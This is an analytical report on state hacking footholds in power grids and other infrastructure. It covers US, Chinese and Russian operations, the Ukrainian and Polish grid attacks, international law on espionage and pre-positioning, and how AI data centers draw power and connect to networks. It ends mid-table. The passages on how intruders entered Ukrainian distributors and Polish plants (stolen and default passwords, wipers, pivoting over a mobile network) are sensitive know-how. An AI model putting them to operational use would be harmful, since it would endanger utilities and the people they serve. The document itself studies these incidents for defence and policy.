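On June 15, 2019, The New York Times reported, citing current and former government officials, that the United States had placed computer code inside Russia's power grid and other targets. According to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Ramps Up Online Attacks on Russian Power Grid, NYT Says*, the United States had probed the grid since at least 2012 but was now acting more aggressively. There was no evidence that the United States had turned off any power.

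The officials said the code was partly a warning to Russia and partly a way to be ready for cyberattacks in a major conflict, SecurityWeek reported. CERT-EU's *US & Russia mutually targeting their power grids* (2019), a memo from the cybersecurity team of the European Union's institutions, adds that American officials worried that Russian hackers might cause blackouts before the 2020 presidential election.

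President Trump said the story was untrue and called it "a virtual act of Treason." The newspaper had suggested that nobody had told him about the intrusions, and if that is right, his denial is weak evidence against the story. A 2018 law also let the secretary of defense approve clandestine cyber operations, so the military may not have needed Trump's approval.

Russia gave two different responses on June 17. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov noted Trump's denial and said that if agencies were acting without telling the president, cyberwar against Russia was "a hypothetical possibility," according to the Russian state news agency TASS. The same day, an unnamed security source told Russian news agencies that Russia had detected and neutralized American attempts to attack the control systems of its infrastructure. The Moscow Times' *Russia Thwarts U.S. Cyber Attacks on Its Infrastructure* (2019)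 reports both statements. The source's claim would confirm part of the American story, but Russian officials had reason to say the grid was well defended whether or not they had found anything.

Thomas Rid, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, doubted the report because "publicity burns capabilities," according to the BBC's *US and Russia clash over power grid 'hack attacks'*. Russia would now search its grid and probably find any code. Rid also thought the grid was so large and complex that hackers would struggle to keep code in place for long.

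CERT-EU thought the publicity was probably part of the deterrent. The United States might have accepted losing some of its access to deliver a warning. It might also have exaggerated how much access it had. Neither government is known to have published the code or identified an affected power company, so outsiders cannot tell whether the foothold was real or a bluff.

If the aim was deterrence, the United States at least let the target know about its access. China is not known to have done this before Microsoft exposed Volt Typhoon.

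### China's National Time Service Center

On October 19, 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates and distributes the country's official time. The center serves telecommunications, finance, energy, transport, mapping and defense, according to *China finds “irrefutable evidence” of US NSA cyberattacks on time Authority* (Paganini, 2025). These sectors need closely synchronized clocks. Grid operators, for example, compare measurements taken at the same instant in distant places.

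The ministry alleged that from March 25, 2022, the NSA exploited a flaw in the messaging service of an unnamed foreign phone brand to take information from employees' phones. From April 18, 2023, according to the ministry, the NSA repeatedly used stolen passwords to get into the center's computers (Bloomberg Law, *China Says It Found Evidence of US Cyber Attack on State Agency*, 2025). The ministry also counted 42 "special cyberattack weapons" used against several internal networks (Fortune, 2025). It dated the attacks from 2022 to 2024.

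China presented this as a threat of sabotage. *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily, listed the possible results as communication failures, disrupted finance, power cuts, paralyzed transport and failed space launches.

The ministry said it had "irrefutable evidence" of the attacks. Even if its account of the break-in is accurate, most of what it describes is consistent with espionage. Phone data and passwords are ordinary targets for an intelligence agency, and the center's defense work would give the NSA a reason to spy on it. The number of hacking tools is weak evidence of planned sabotage unless some of them could alter or stop the time signal. MLex's *China accuses US NSA of cyberattacks against Beijing's timekeeping hub* (2025) mentions attempts to get into a high-precision system at the center, which would be a more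 worrying target, but the attempts alone don't establish their purpose.

China's argument about the time center resembles the American one about Volt Typhoon: officials found an intruder close to something many services depend on and reasoned from the damage the intruder could do. China's public case for planned sabotage is weaker, however. The American agencies also had evidence that the hackers were interested in control equipment, and some of the victims had few secrets to steal, whereas the time center has obvious intelligence value. China's attribution to the NSA also comes from an intelligence service that has been linked to hacking itself, as the United States and its allies accuse its contractors of hacking telephone companies.

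### The blackout in Caracas

The United States is not reported to have used its access to cut the power in any of these three cases. It may have done so in Venezuela. On January 3, 2026, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas while parts of the city were dark. Trump said the lights "were largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have." Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped by "layering different effects."

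Former officials and security experts saw signs of a military cyber operation in the blackout during the Maduro raid, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). US officials briefed on the raid later told The New York Times that cyberattacks had caused the outages and disrupted air defense radars. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* also cites Robert Lee of Dragos, who said such an attack was technically possible.

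There is good evidence that physical damage caused the outages. Brumfield's CyberScoop article, *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, describes photographs and videos of serious damage to at least three substations. Experts who reviewed them thought the damage could explain the outages without a cyberattack. According to Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm in conflicts, Venezuela's state power company said an attack had severely damaged two substations, Panamericana and Escuela Militar, and put several power lines out of service.

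The United States probably used cyber operations in the raid, since Caine said Cyber Command took part. Anonymous officials claim that these operations cut the power, but no one has published forensic evidence. Hackers might have switched off power in some areas while weapons damaged the supply to others. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, also finds it unclear what the cyber part of the operation achieved.

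If the officials are right, the United States cut a city's power to help its forces during the raid, which is the kind of attack it fears from China. The raid would still reveal little about footholds, because the public accounts do not establish when the Americans got into the grid or how long they stayed.

### What the law says about spying

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the standard reference on how international law applies to hacking. A group of legal experts wrote it, and it does not bind governments. Under its Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method used might.

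Most of the experts thought that an otherwise unlawful operation stays unlawful when its purpose is spying, while a minority thought espionage could be an exception. *Peacetime cyber espionage*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center in Tallinn, notes that countries usually ban such spying under their own laws. A hacker can therefore be guilty of a crime under the victim country's law even if the hacker's government has broken no international rule.

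The United States takes a permissive view of accessing computers in other countries. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, argued that there is no treaty against espionage and that many governments practice it. In 2021 the United States said that remote operations on computers in another country are not automatically unlawful, most clearly when they have little or no effect there.

Many governments disagree. Brazil holds that intercepting another country's telecommunications violates that country's sovereignty. Terry (2024) argues in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* that a recent African Union statement has made it very difficult to maintain that harmless intrusions are lawful.

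### The legal status of a dormant foothold

A dormant foothold raises the same question about sovereignty, but the possible harm is greater. The *Tallinn Manual*'s test depends mainly on effects, such as physical damage, lost functionality or interference with the work of government. Roguski writes in *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace* that most of the experts who wrote the manual did not consider it a violation to install and keep malicious code in a foreign system. Just Security's essay says the experts could not reach a consensus. On either account, the manual offers little help to a government when one of its country's power companies has been compromised but service has not been disrupted.

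States have taken several positions, many of them collected in CCDCOE's *Sovereignty*:

- France considers any unauthorized penetration of its systems by another state a breach of sovereignty.
- Germany and the Netherlands endorse the manual's approach. Germany adds that an effect on critical infrastructure may point to a violation but cannot establish one alone.
- The Czech Republic lists damage or disruption with a significant effect on national security, the economy, public health or the environment.
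- Britain said in 2018 that current law contains no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations to break.

Roguski favors a test close to the French one. Sovereignty includes the right to decide who may enter a territory and exercise power there, so unauthorized presence should be enough to violate it. Roguski cites the 1949 Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by clearing mines from its waters without consent, even though Albania had neglected its own duties.

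Opponents of such a rule reply that governments constantly spy inside each other's territory and that the law on entry varies by setting. An aircraft needs permission to enter foreign airspace, but a warship may pass peacefully through another country's coastal waters and a satellite may fly overhead. The opponents argue that states have not developed a general ban on entry in cyberspace.

Just Security's essay gives a practical reason to treat dormant malware as a violation. A government that knows about the malware can no longer be sure of its power supply and may have to build backups, so the code imposes costs before anyone activates it. But ordinary espionage also imposes costs on its victims. Littleton would have had to rebuild much of its network whatever the hackers wanted.

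Much of this debate is about malware, but Volt Typhoon mostly used stolen passwords and tools already on its victims' computers. These methods are even harder to object to than malware under a test based on effects, although the French test requires only an unauthorized login.

### When a foothold becomes an attack

Stronger prohibitions apply when an intruder uses the access. The UN Charter bans the use of force, and a cyberattack that causes significant physical damage or injury would probably count as force. A dormant foothold does not, according to Just Security's analysis, because the intruder still controls it and may never activate it.

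A cyberattack that causes a blackout may not count as a use of force. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* describes an intelligence service cutting power to tens of thousands of homes, many of them for days, with no physical damage or reported injuries. The center considers it doubtful that this would be a use of force, and thinks it even less likely to be an "armed attack," the higher threshold for self-defense. Deaths in a hospital without power could change that assessment.

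The United States suggested in Geneva that pre-positioning could be an act of war. That may have been a useful warning, but these legal analyses offer little support for the claim while the access remains unused.

International law also forbids one state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as foreign policy. Hidden access usually does not coerce anyone, but it could if the intruder revealed it and demanded something. If China threatened to use its footholds unless the United States abandoned Taiwan, it would be easier to argue that China was unlawfully intervening in American foreign policy, even though nothing in the victims' networks had changed.

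A state harmed by another state's unlawful act may respond with countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful. They must be proportionate, cannot involve force, and must aim to make the other state stop or repair the harm. Just Security's essay applies these conditions to the reported American code in Russia. Preparing for a future war or deterring future attacks would not qualify. The United States could make a better case that it was trying to stop a Russian campaign already under way against its own grid.

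### What the UN norm covers

In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including representatives of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a norm that states should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the use and operation" of it. The UN General Assembly endorsed the group's report.

The norm is voluntary. It uses "should" rather than "must" and refers only to activity "contrary to" a state's existing obligations under international law. CCDCOE concludes that no separate legal rule against attacking critical infrastructure has emerged. It also notes that such operations have become frequent and that governments often have not condemned them specifically.

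The norm's wording clearly covers shutting down a water plant in peacetime, but it does not mention breaking in, copying engineering files or keeping a password for later. The United States and China can therefore endorse the norm and keep footholds without plainly contradicting its text. Preparing to damage infrastructure arguably defeats the norm's purpose. Just Security's essay favors a strong presumption against operations involving infrastructure, though it accepts that reasonable people may disagree about preparation and deterrence.

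### Whether American and Chinese conduct are equivalent

The United States has tried to distinguish spying from sabotage. In June 2021 President Biden warned President Putin that 16 infrastructure sectors should be off-limits to cyberattacks. The administration separated "destructive" hacks from conventional espionage, according to Reiss Center on Law and Security (2024). Pre-positioning fits neither category well, and interface, a European think tank, places Volt Typhoon between them, as more aggressive than political espionage but below armed conflict.

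Nitro Zeus is the strongest case for treating American and Chinese conduct as equivalent. American hackers reportedly entered another country's networks in peacetime so that the United States could disable that country's power and communications in a war. If China did the same, it followed an American example. A government that keeps such options will have trouble persuading others that they are illegitimate.

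American officials could reply that the targets differ, since their complaint in Geneva was about civilian infrastructure. Disabling an air defense system hinders an enemy's armed forces, while cutting off a small town's water mainly harms its residents. The law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects, and the small water and electricity companies that Volt Typhoon targeted are hard to describe as anything but civilian.

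The distinction is sound, but the United States did not consistently observe it. Nitro Zeus covered power and communications as well as air defenses, and its planners warned that it could significantly affect civilians. They knew that a grid is easier to shut down than to restart. The code reportedly placed in Russia was also in a power grid. Just Security's essay compares planting malware in such systems to the nuclear strategy of threatening an enemy's population instead of its forces.

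Power grids are difficult to classify because they often supply both civilians and the military. A grid can be a lawful wartime target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage, but the attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians. By that standard, China could make a better argument for targeting the power supply of a base in Guam than for targeting Littleton. The United States would likewise have a better argument for targeting the power supply of an Iranian radar than that of a whole city.

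The two governments may also have wanted access for different purposes. American officials described Nitro Zeus as a response to Iranian aggression, while the FBI described Volt Typhoon as support for an invasion of Taiwan. This difference matters morally, but governments disagree about who the aggressor would be. China, which claims Taiwan, could describe disrupting American infrastructure as a way to keep a foreign power out.

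The United States has stronger grounds to object to China's targeting of small civilian utilities than to pre-positioning in general. How the two countries' operations compare in scale is unknown. Investigators have spent years searching American networks for Volt Typhoon and have published their findings, while American operations are known mainly from a few leaks and accusations. A longer list of Chinese intrusions may therefore partly reflect fuller disclosure by the victims and their suppliers.

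## Ukraine and Poland: footholds that were used

Volt Typhoon has caused no publicly known outage, but Russian hackers have used footholds in power companies to cut off electricity in Ukraine several times since 2015. In December 2025, hackers also damaged equipment at energy sites across Poland, though no customers lost power. Investigators have reconstructed several of these attacks in enough detail to show what an intruder still has to do after getting in and how long the disruption lasts.

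### The Ukrainian blackouts

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. Assante, Lee and Tim Conway examined the attacks in E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report for the American electricity industry. They called them the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power outages. The US government attributes the attacks to the Russian state.

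The hackers appear to have got in more than six months earlier by emailing malicious Word and Excel files to office staff. They stole passwords and used the companies' own remote-access connections to move from the office network into operational technology (OT). That is a step further than Volt Typhoon is known to have gone at the American water utility.

The hackers still had to prepare the attack. They learned to operate the different control software used at each of the three companies, and they wrote malicious firmware (software built into a device) for the converters that pass commands to substations. E-ISAC and SANS had high confidence that the hackers tested their methods in advance, probably on their own equipment.

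On the day of the attack, the hackers opened the breakers through the operators' control software, much as an employee would. They used malware only to slow the recovery, erasing computers and disabling the converters so that staff could not close the breakers remotely. They also set some backup power supplies to switch off and flooded a call center with thousands of calls. The number of affected substations is given as at least 27 in the 2016 report and more than 50 in CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a case study from the Idaho National Laboratory.

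The companies restored power by switching to manual operation, and CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* notes that the substations needed work on site. But two months later, American investigators reported in CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* that all three companies were still running under constraints. The investigators had interviewed staff but could not review the technical evidence. E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers.

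The security company ESET attributes the 2015 blackout, and another in December 2016, to Sandworm, a group that researchers commonly identify as Unit 74455 of Russian military intelligence, the GRU. In 2016 the hackers attacked a transmission substation, part of the high-voltage network, according to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*. Sandworm developed malware that can communicate directly with equipment at energy companies. In April 2022 the group tried to cause a blackout by using a new version at a regional Ukrainian energy company, but Ukraine's computer emergency team stopped the attack.

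Sandworm succeeded again that October. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) found in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* that the hackers had probably tripped a substation's breakers with tools already present in the control system. Volt Typhoon similarly uses tools already present on office networks.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Sandworm Disrupted Power in Ukraine Using Novel OT Techniques* reports that the intrusion began in June 2022 or earlier and that the outage came on October 10. Two days later the hackers erased data, apparently to hinder the investigation. They may have had access to the control system for up to three months. According to Industrial News' *Sandworm unveiled as October 2022 Ukraine infrastructure hackers*, Mandiant, which investigated the attack, thought the hackers could have developed the OT part of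 it in as little as two months.

The outage coincided with mass missile strikes on infrastructure across Ukraine, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Used OT Attack to Disrupt Power in Ukraine*. The timing may have been a coincidence, but if it was deliberate, the hackers used their access to support a military operation, which is what American officials fear China would do with Volt Typhoon's access. As with the blackout in Caracas, it is hard to judge how much the hackers added to the disruption, because the missiles were hitting infrastructure at the same time.

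### The attacks on Poland

On December 29, 2025, during frost and snowstorms, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that heated the homes of nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, compared the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later.

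At the farms, the hackers targeted the substations that connect each site to the grid. Companies usually run these remotely, with no staff on site. Every substation had a Fortinet firewall that was reachable from the internet and required only a password to log in. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, which may explain how the hackers got into so many.

They found that many devices inside still had their default passwords. They corrupted or erased the software of the controllers that connect each substation to the grid company, and in two cases destroyed files on protective relays. They also wiped some operators' computers. They changed the addresses of other communication devices so staff could not reach them, and reset the firewalls, which removed most of the evidence of how they got in. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating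 electricity.

Investigators found traces of earlier activity at some of the sites. The hackers had changed settings on an operator's computer on December 8, and on Christmas Day they had scanned networks and tried to log in at other sites.

They had probably been in the large heat and power plant's network for much longer. Between March and July 2025, an intruder explored the network, looked mostly at machines with "scada" in their names (a term for systems that supervise industrial equipment), and copied the plant's entire password database. Late in the year, hackers stole passwords there again. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was behind both thefts, but the interest in control systems and the quiet period after the first theft suggested that one intruder had waited and come back.

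An investigator who found the first intrusion in August would have seen stolen passwords, an interest in control systems and then silence. Similar evidence led the American agencies to conclude that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning, and the investigator would probably have been right to draw the same conclusion. But the plant had also lost sensitive information about its operations, so espionage would have been a reasonable reading too.

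On December 29, the hackers used an administrator's access to send a wiper, a program that destroys data, to computers across the plant's network. Security software detected the wiper when it altered decoy files, and stopped it on more than 100 machines where it was already running. The hackers modified the program and tried again that day, apparently without success. They also tried to overwrite the plant's server disks.

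CERT Polska considered the manufacturing company an opportunistic target with no connection to the others. Criminals had already posted the company's firewall settings on a public forum. The hackers in Littleton may likewise have simply found an unpatched firewall, but hackers who choose a victim by chance may still intend sabotage.

### The second heat and power plant

The hackers came closest to cutting off a service at a smaller plant that supplied heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska published the details only in August 2026, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

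The hackers reached the heat plant through a wind farm they had already broken into. The farm's cellular router was on a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with its sites. A badly chosen setting let any device on that network contact any other, including a controller at the plant that still had its default password. The hackers did not need to break through the plant's firewall, and they failed when they tried to log in to it from the inside.

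The attackers first scanned the mobile network on December 18. Over the next 11 days, they mapped the plant's systems and connected to three of the controllers that run its machinery. On the morning of December 29, they attacked the plant, stopping controllers and locking staff out with new passwords. A steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water shut down, and the plant could no longer produce heat and electricity together.

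Staff began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., while the hackers were still connected. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of the control programs. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

The staff assumed that a contractor doing maintenance that day had caused the stoppage by mistake, so they reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. The staff had erased the controllers' logs when they reset them, and the hackers had damaged the device they came through beyond recovery. Investigators could trace the attack only because a router at the wind farm ran older software that kept its records through a reset, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

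### How close Poland came to a blackout

Officials gave conflicting accounts of the danger. A senior Polish minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout, while Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system had never been at risk. The British government said in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. That figure probably comes from the large plant, which sells heat to half a million customers.

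CERT Polska's technical account mostly supports what Tusk said about electricity. The hackers' access to the farms might have let them interrupt generation, but losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly 5 percent of Poland's output. Dragos thought the hackers could use such access to cause disruption if they learned more about each site or got into many more sites at once.

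The heat supply was probably in more danger. At the smaller plant, little more than the staff's quick work and backups protected customers. At the large plant, the wiper targeted office computers and, as far as ESET could tell, had no functions for industrial equipment. If the wiper had finished running, the plant might have kept producing heat while its staff lost the records and computers they needed to manage it.

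### Which Russian agency was responsible

Investigators suspected Russia but disagreed about which of its agencies was behind the attacks. CERT Polska found that the hijacked servers and routers the hackers used largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra, Berserk Bear or Dragonfly, which researchers link to the Federal Security Service (FSB). ESET and Dragos attributed the attacks, with moderate confidence, to Sandworm or a group that overlaps with it, and therefore to the GRU.

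ESET and CERT Polska reached different conclusions partly because they relied on different evidence. ESET studied the wiper, which resembled one Sandworm had used in Ukraine. The hackers had also spread it through a network in a way Sandworm often does, and ESET knew of no other group that had recently used wipers against targets in the European Union. CERT Polska saw some of the same similarities but considered them too general to identify a group, because the programs shared little distinctive code.

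Both could be partly right. ESET had not seen how the hackers first got in, and it acknowledged that another group might have done the early work. It had confirmed a case in 2025 in which one group broke into Ukrainian organizations and passed its access to Sandworm. Dragos believes SYLVANITE does the same for VOLTZITE in the United States.

On July 13, 2026, the European Union and Britain blamed the FSB's signals intelligence arm, the 16th Centre, in statements that included no technical evidence. President Vladimir Putin had called European allegations of sabotage baseless the month before, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. CERT Polska did not say who attacked the smaller plant. It was very likely the same people, because the hackers reached it through one of the compromised wind farms and disabled the same kind of device in the same way.

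If the governments are right, the attack shows that a group's history does not reliably predict how it will use a foothold. CERT Polska wrote that nobody had publicly described destructive activity by this group before. An analyst who found the group in a Polish power company in the summer of 2025 would have had some reason to assume it was spying. Officials make a similar assumption about Salt Typhoon, though the stolen call records also support that one.

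The European response fits the restraint that Lindsay described. The European Union and Britain publicly assigned blame and imposed sanctions more than six months after the attacks.

### From a foothold to an outage

Five of the attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Known time from entry to effect | What the hackers disrupted | Length of the disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Ukrainian power distributors, December 2015 | More than six months | Power to about 225,000 customers | Several hours |
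| Ukrainian energy facility, October 2022 | More than three months | Power, through a substation | Temporary |
| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | At least three weeks at some sites | Remote monitoring and control | No customer outage |
| Large Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | About nine months, if one group was responsible throughout | Data on some computers | No customer outage |
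| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | 11 days | A steam turbine and water treatment | Short, with no customer outage |

The times are minimums, because each starts from the earliest trace investigators found. In most cases the hackers had access for months before they did any damage, so a victim who finds an intruder early may have time to act. For the same reason, it is not very reassuring if an intruder has done nothing for half a year.

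The smaller Polish plant is the exception, because the hackers needed less than two weeks to stop a turbine there. Buchanan argued that a government that waits for a crisis before breaking in has almost certainly waited too long, which seems right for an attack designed around a particular installation. But these hackers attempted something fairly simple, and they had a head start because they were already inside a wind farm on the same mobile network. A foothold at one company can greatly shorten the time needed to attack another.

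The hackers who attacked Ukraine in 2015 had learned to operate the distributors' control software, and they used it to switch off the power. Those who attacked the Polish farms destroyed the controllers, so nobody, including the hackers, could send commands through them. They may not have known how to stop the turbines, or may only have wanted to cause expensive damage. Either way, access to the controls was not enough to cause an outage.

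Customers suffered less than they might have because Ukrainian staff operated their networks by hand and staff at the Polish plant had copies of their control programs. These measures restored service but did not repair everything the hackers had broken. Even after a short outage, a company can need months to finish repairs, and a second attack during that time could do more harm.

Manual operation helps less when the service itself depends on computers. In December 2023, hackers attacked the Ukrainian mobile carrier Kyivstar and interrupted service nationwide. Workers can restore power by closing breakers by hand, but a carrier can't route millions of calls manually and has to rebuild its systems before customers get their service back. The short blackouts in Ukraine are therefore a poor guide to how long an outage might last after an attack on a network provider.

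### The footholds missing from the record

These attacks don't show how likely a hacker is to use a foothold for sabotage. They are well known because the hackers acted. To calculate a rate, an analyst would also need to count the footholds that hackers abandoned, lost or still hold, and most of those are secret or undiscovered. The same five attacks could come from ten Russian footholds, a rate of 50 percent, or from a thousand, a rate of half a percent.

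The public record contains a few hints about the missing cases. The American team that went to Ukraine after the 2015 blackout interviewed six organizations. Hackers had broken into all six but disrupted operations at only three. The team had chosen organizations with direct experience of the attack, so half is not a reliable estimate of how often footholds lead to an outage. The same hackers had also sent malicious documents to many other Ukrainian organizations.

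Sandworm had targeted companies in Poland, including energy companies, for about ten years, and ESET says it was typically spying. Counting only the attacks of December 2025 would make sabotage seem much more common than it was. The older record could mislead in the opposite direction. An analyst in 2021 would have seen several years of spying and might have expected it to continue, but Sandworm attacked Polish logistics companies with destructive malware in October 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

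Some sabotage is also missing from the known cases. If the smaller Polish plant had stopped on an ordinary day, the stoppage would have been blamed on a contractor's mistake. Other companies may have blamed faulty equipment or their own staff for outages that hackers caused, though nobody knows how many. But unused footholds probably far outnumber unrecognized attacks, so the known cases most likely exaggerate how often access leads to sabotage.

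The missing cases affect the dwell times as well. If defenders remove an intruder in the second month, the public never learns whether an attack would have followed in the seventh. A foothold that is still dormant has no final dwell time yet. The table shows how long hackers waited in cases where they eventually acted. A company that has just found an intruder cannot use those figures to work out how much time it has left, or whether an attack was coming.

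The political circumstances also limit the comparison with China. Russia was already in conflict with Ukraine in 2015 and was fighting a full-scale war there in 2022. Poland is the closer parallel to the United States because it was not at war with Russia in December 2025. The Polish case shows that a government may carry out sabotage without waiting for open war, but it is only one case, and Russia's leaders may accept risks that China's would not.

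## What access to power and networks would give an intruder at an AI data center

The blackouts that hackers caused in Ukraine lasted hours. An outage of that length at an AI data center could interrupt a model's training, but the company could resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and would probably lose less than a day of training. The site's power supply also carries information about the work inside, which a small town's supply mostly doesn't. Both the limited loss from an outage and the information in the power supply affect why an intruder might want a foothold there.

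### How electricity and data reach a large site

The largest AI data centers can draw as much electricity as San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts on average. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

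These figures cover only the computing equipment. Epoch AI usually adds 20 to 40 percent for cooling and other needs. The computers at New Carlisle alone can draw about 26 times Littleton's peak demand.

High-voltage transmission lines normally carry electricity to a substation near the site, where transformers lower the voltage. Other equipment lowers the voltage again and distributes the power to racks of chips. One rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system consumes 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering research. About 200 of these racks would use as much power as Littleton does at peak demand.

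Some sites also generate their own power, often with gas turbines. This lets them open before their grid connection is ready, though nearly all connect eventually, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Most have rows of diesel generators in case the main supply fails.

Generators take time to start, so a data center also needs an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches the computers to batteries as soon as the voltage drops. The batteries last only long enough to cover a brief disturbance or to get a generator running. Some sites use a spinning flywheel connected to a diesel engine instead. The cooling system needs backup too, because the chips would soon overheat without cooling.

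Data center operators have often bought enough generators to carry the full load. But Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. A company that mainly trains models may have decided that occasionally losing a few hours of training costs less than buying hundreds of generators.

Fiber-optic cables, usually following more than one route, connect the site to the internet, to customers and to the company's other sites. A separate and much faster network connects the chips inside. Training on a single site depends mostly on that internal network, so it could continue for a while if the outside cables failed. But customers would lose service from the site, and a training run spread over several sites could stall. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that such distributed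 training is increasingly successful.

Different organizations usually run these systems. The utility operates the transmission line and often the substation, the site's operator runs the batteries, generators and cooling, and telecommunications carriers own much of the fiber. A foothold in one organization's network wouldn't automatically give an intruder access to the others.

### The load losses in Virginia

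An accident on July 10, 2024, showed how much a group of data centers and the surrounding grid can affect each other. *Incident Review*, by the grid standards body NERC, reconstructs the event second by second.

At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then tried several times from each end to reconnect it. The damage was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit, making six in total over 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

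The grid's protective equipment worked correctly. The data centers' own equipment responded to the low voltage by switching them to backup power, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Some uninterruptible power supplies return a site to the grid once the voltage recovers. Others count the disturbances and, after several close together, keep the site on backup until staff reconnect it by hand. Most of the load, about 1,260 megawatts, disconnected at the third fault and stayed off the grid for hours.

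The grid suddenly had more generation than it needed. Its frequency rose from 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was boosting it. Neither change was dangerous, but grid planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant and had not expected so many customers to disconnect at once.

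A larger accident on July 22, 2026, showed how one group of sites can disturb another. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and neighboring states, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service, and 2,970 megawatts of data center load disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such loss PJM has had. Its operators rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes. An earlier loss, in February 2025, was about 1,500 megawatts.

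These accidents imply that an intruder who cut off one large site could disturb its neighbors and the wider grid, and might care more about that than about the computers. The effect so far has been limited, since even the loss of 3,800 megawatts caused no blackout. The accidents also make a data center's sudden switch to backup power weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary equipment failures have caused such switches three times in Virginia in just over two years, on a much larger scale than a single site.

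The accidents also disrupted computing less than a reader might infer from the figures. The sites moved to backup power, and neither NERC nor PJM reports that their computers stopped. An AI site with enough backup could get through a similar disturbance without losing training time.

### NERC's alerts

NERC set up a task force on large loads a month after the 2024 accident, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026). In September 2025, NERC sent utilities an alert recommending better ways to study, connect and operate large computing sites. NERC's *Level 3 Alert* (2026) notes that utilities' planning studies had not predicted the losses of load. The replies showed that utilities generally lacked adequate procedures for such customers and that demand from computing could grow exponentially over the next four years.

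NERC issued a stronger alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), on May 4. It sets out seven actions, including modeling data centers separately from other industrial customers, testing their connections before they open, and installing devices to record how they behave during disturbances. Utilities had to report on their progress by August 3 but face no penalty for not taking the actions.

On July 16, six days before the largest accident, the federal regulator FERC ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of the year. PJM does not expect the requirement that matters most here, that sites stay connected through brief disturbances, until 2027. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM each sent FERC proposals in November.

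These measures all concern reliability, but they could also limit what an intruder can do, because a site that stays connected through small disturbances is less likely to pass them on to others.

### What an outage would cost a training run

If an outage exceeds what the backup can cover, training stops and the company loses time in three ways. The chips are idle during the outage. Staff then need time to restart the machines, check for faults and reload the model. Finally, the run has to repeat whatever it had done since the last checkpoint. An outage can begin at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval's work:

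Time lost = outage + restart + half the interval between checkpoints

If the outage lasts six hours, the restart takes two, and the company saves a checkpoint every hour, the run loses an average of 6 + 2 + 0.5 = 8.5 hours, where the 0.5 is the work done since the last checkpoint. A 90-day run takes 2,160 hours, so the loss is about 0.4 percent. The table applies the same assumptions to other interruptions.

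| Interruption | Time lost | Share of a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
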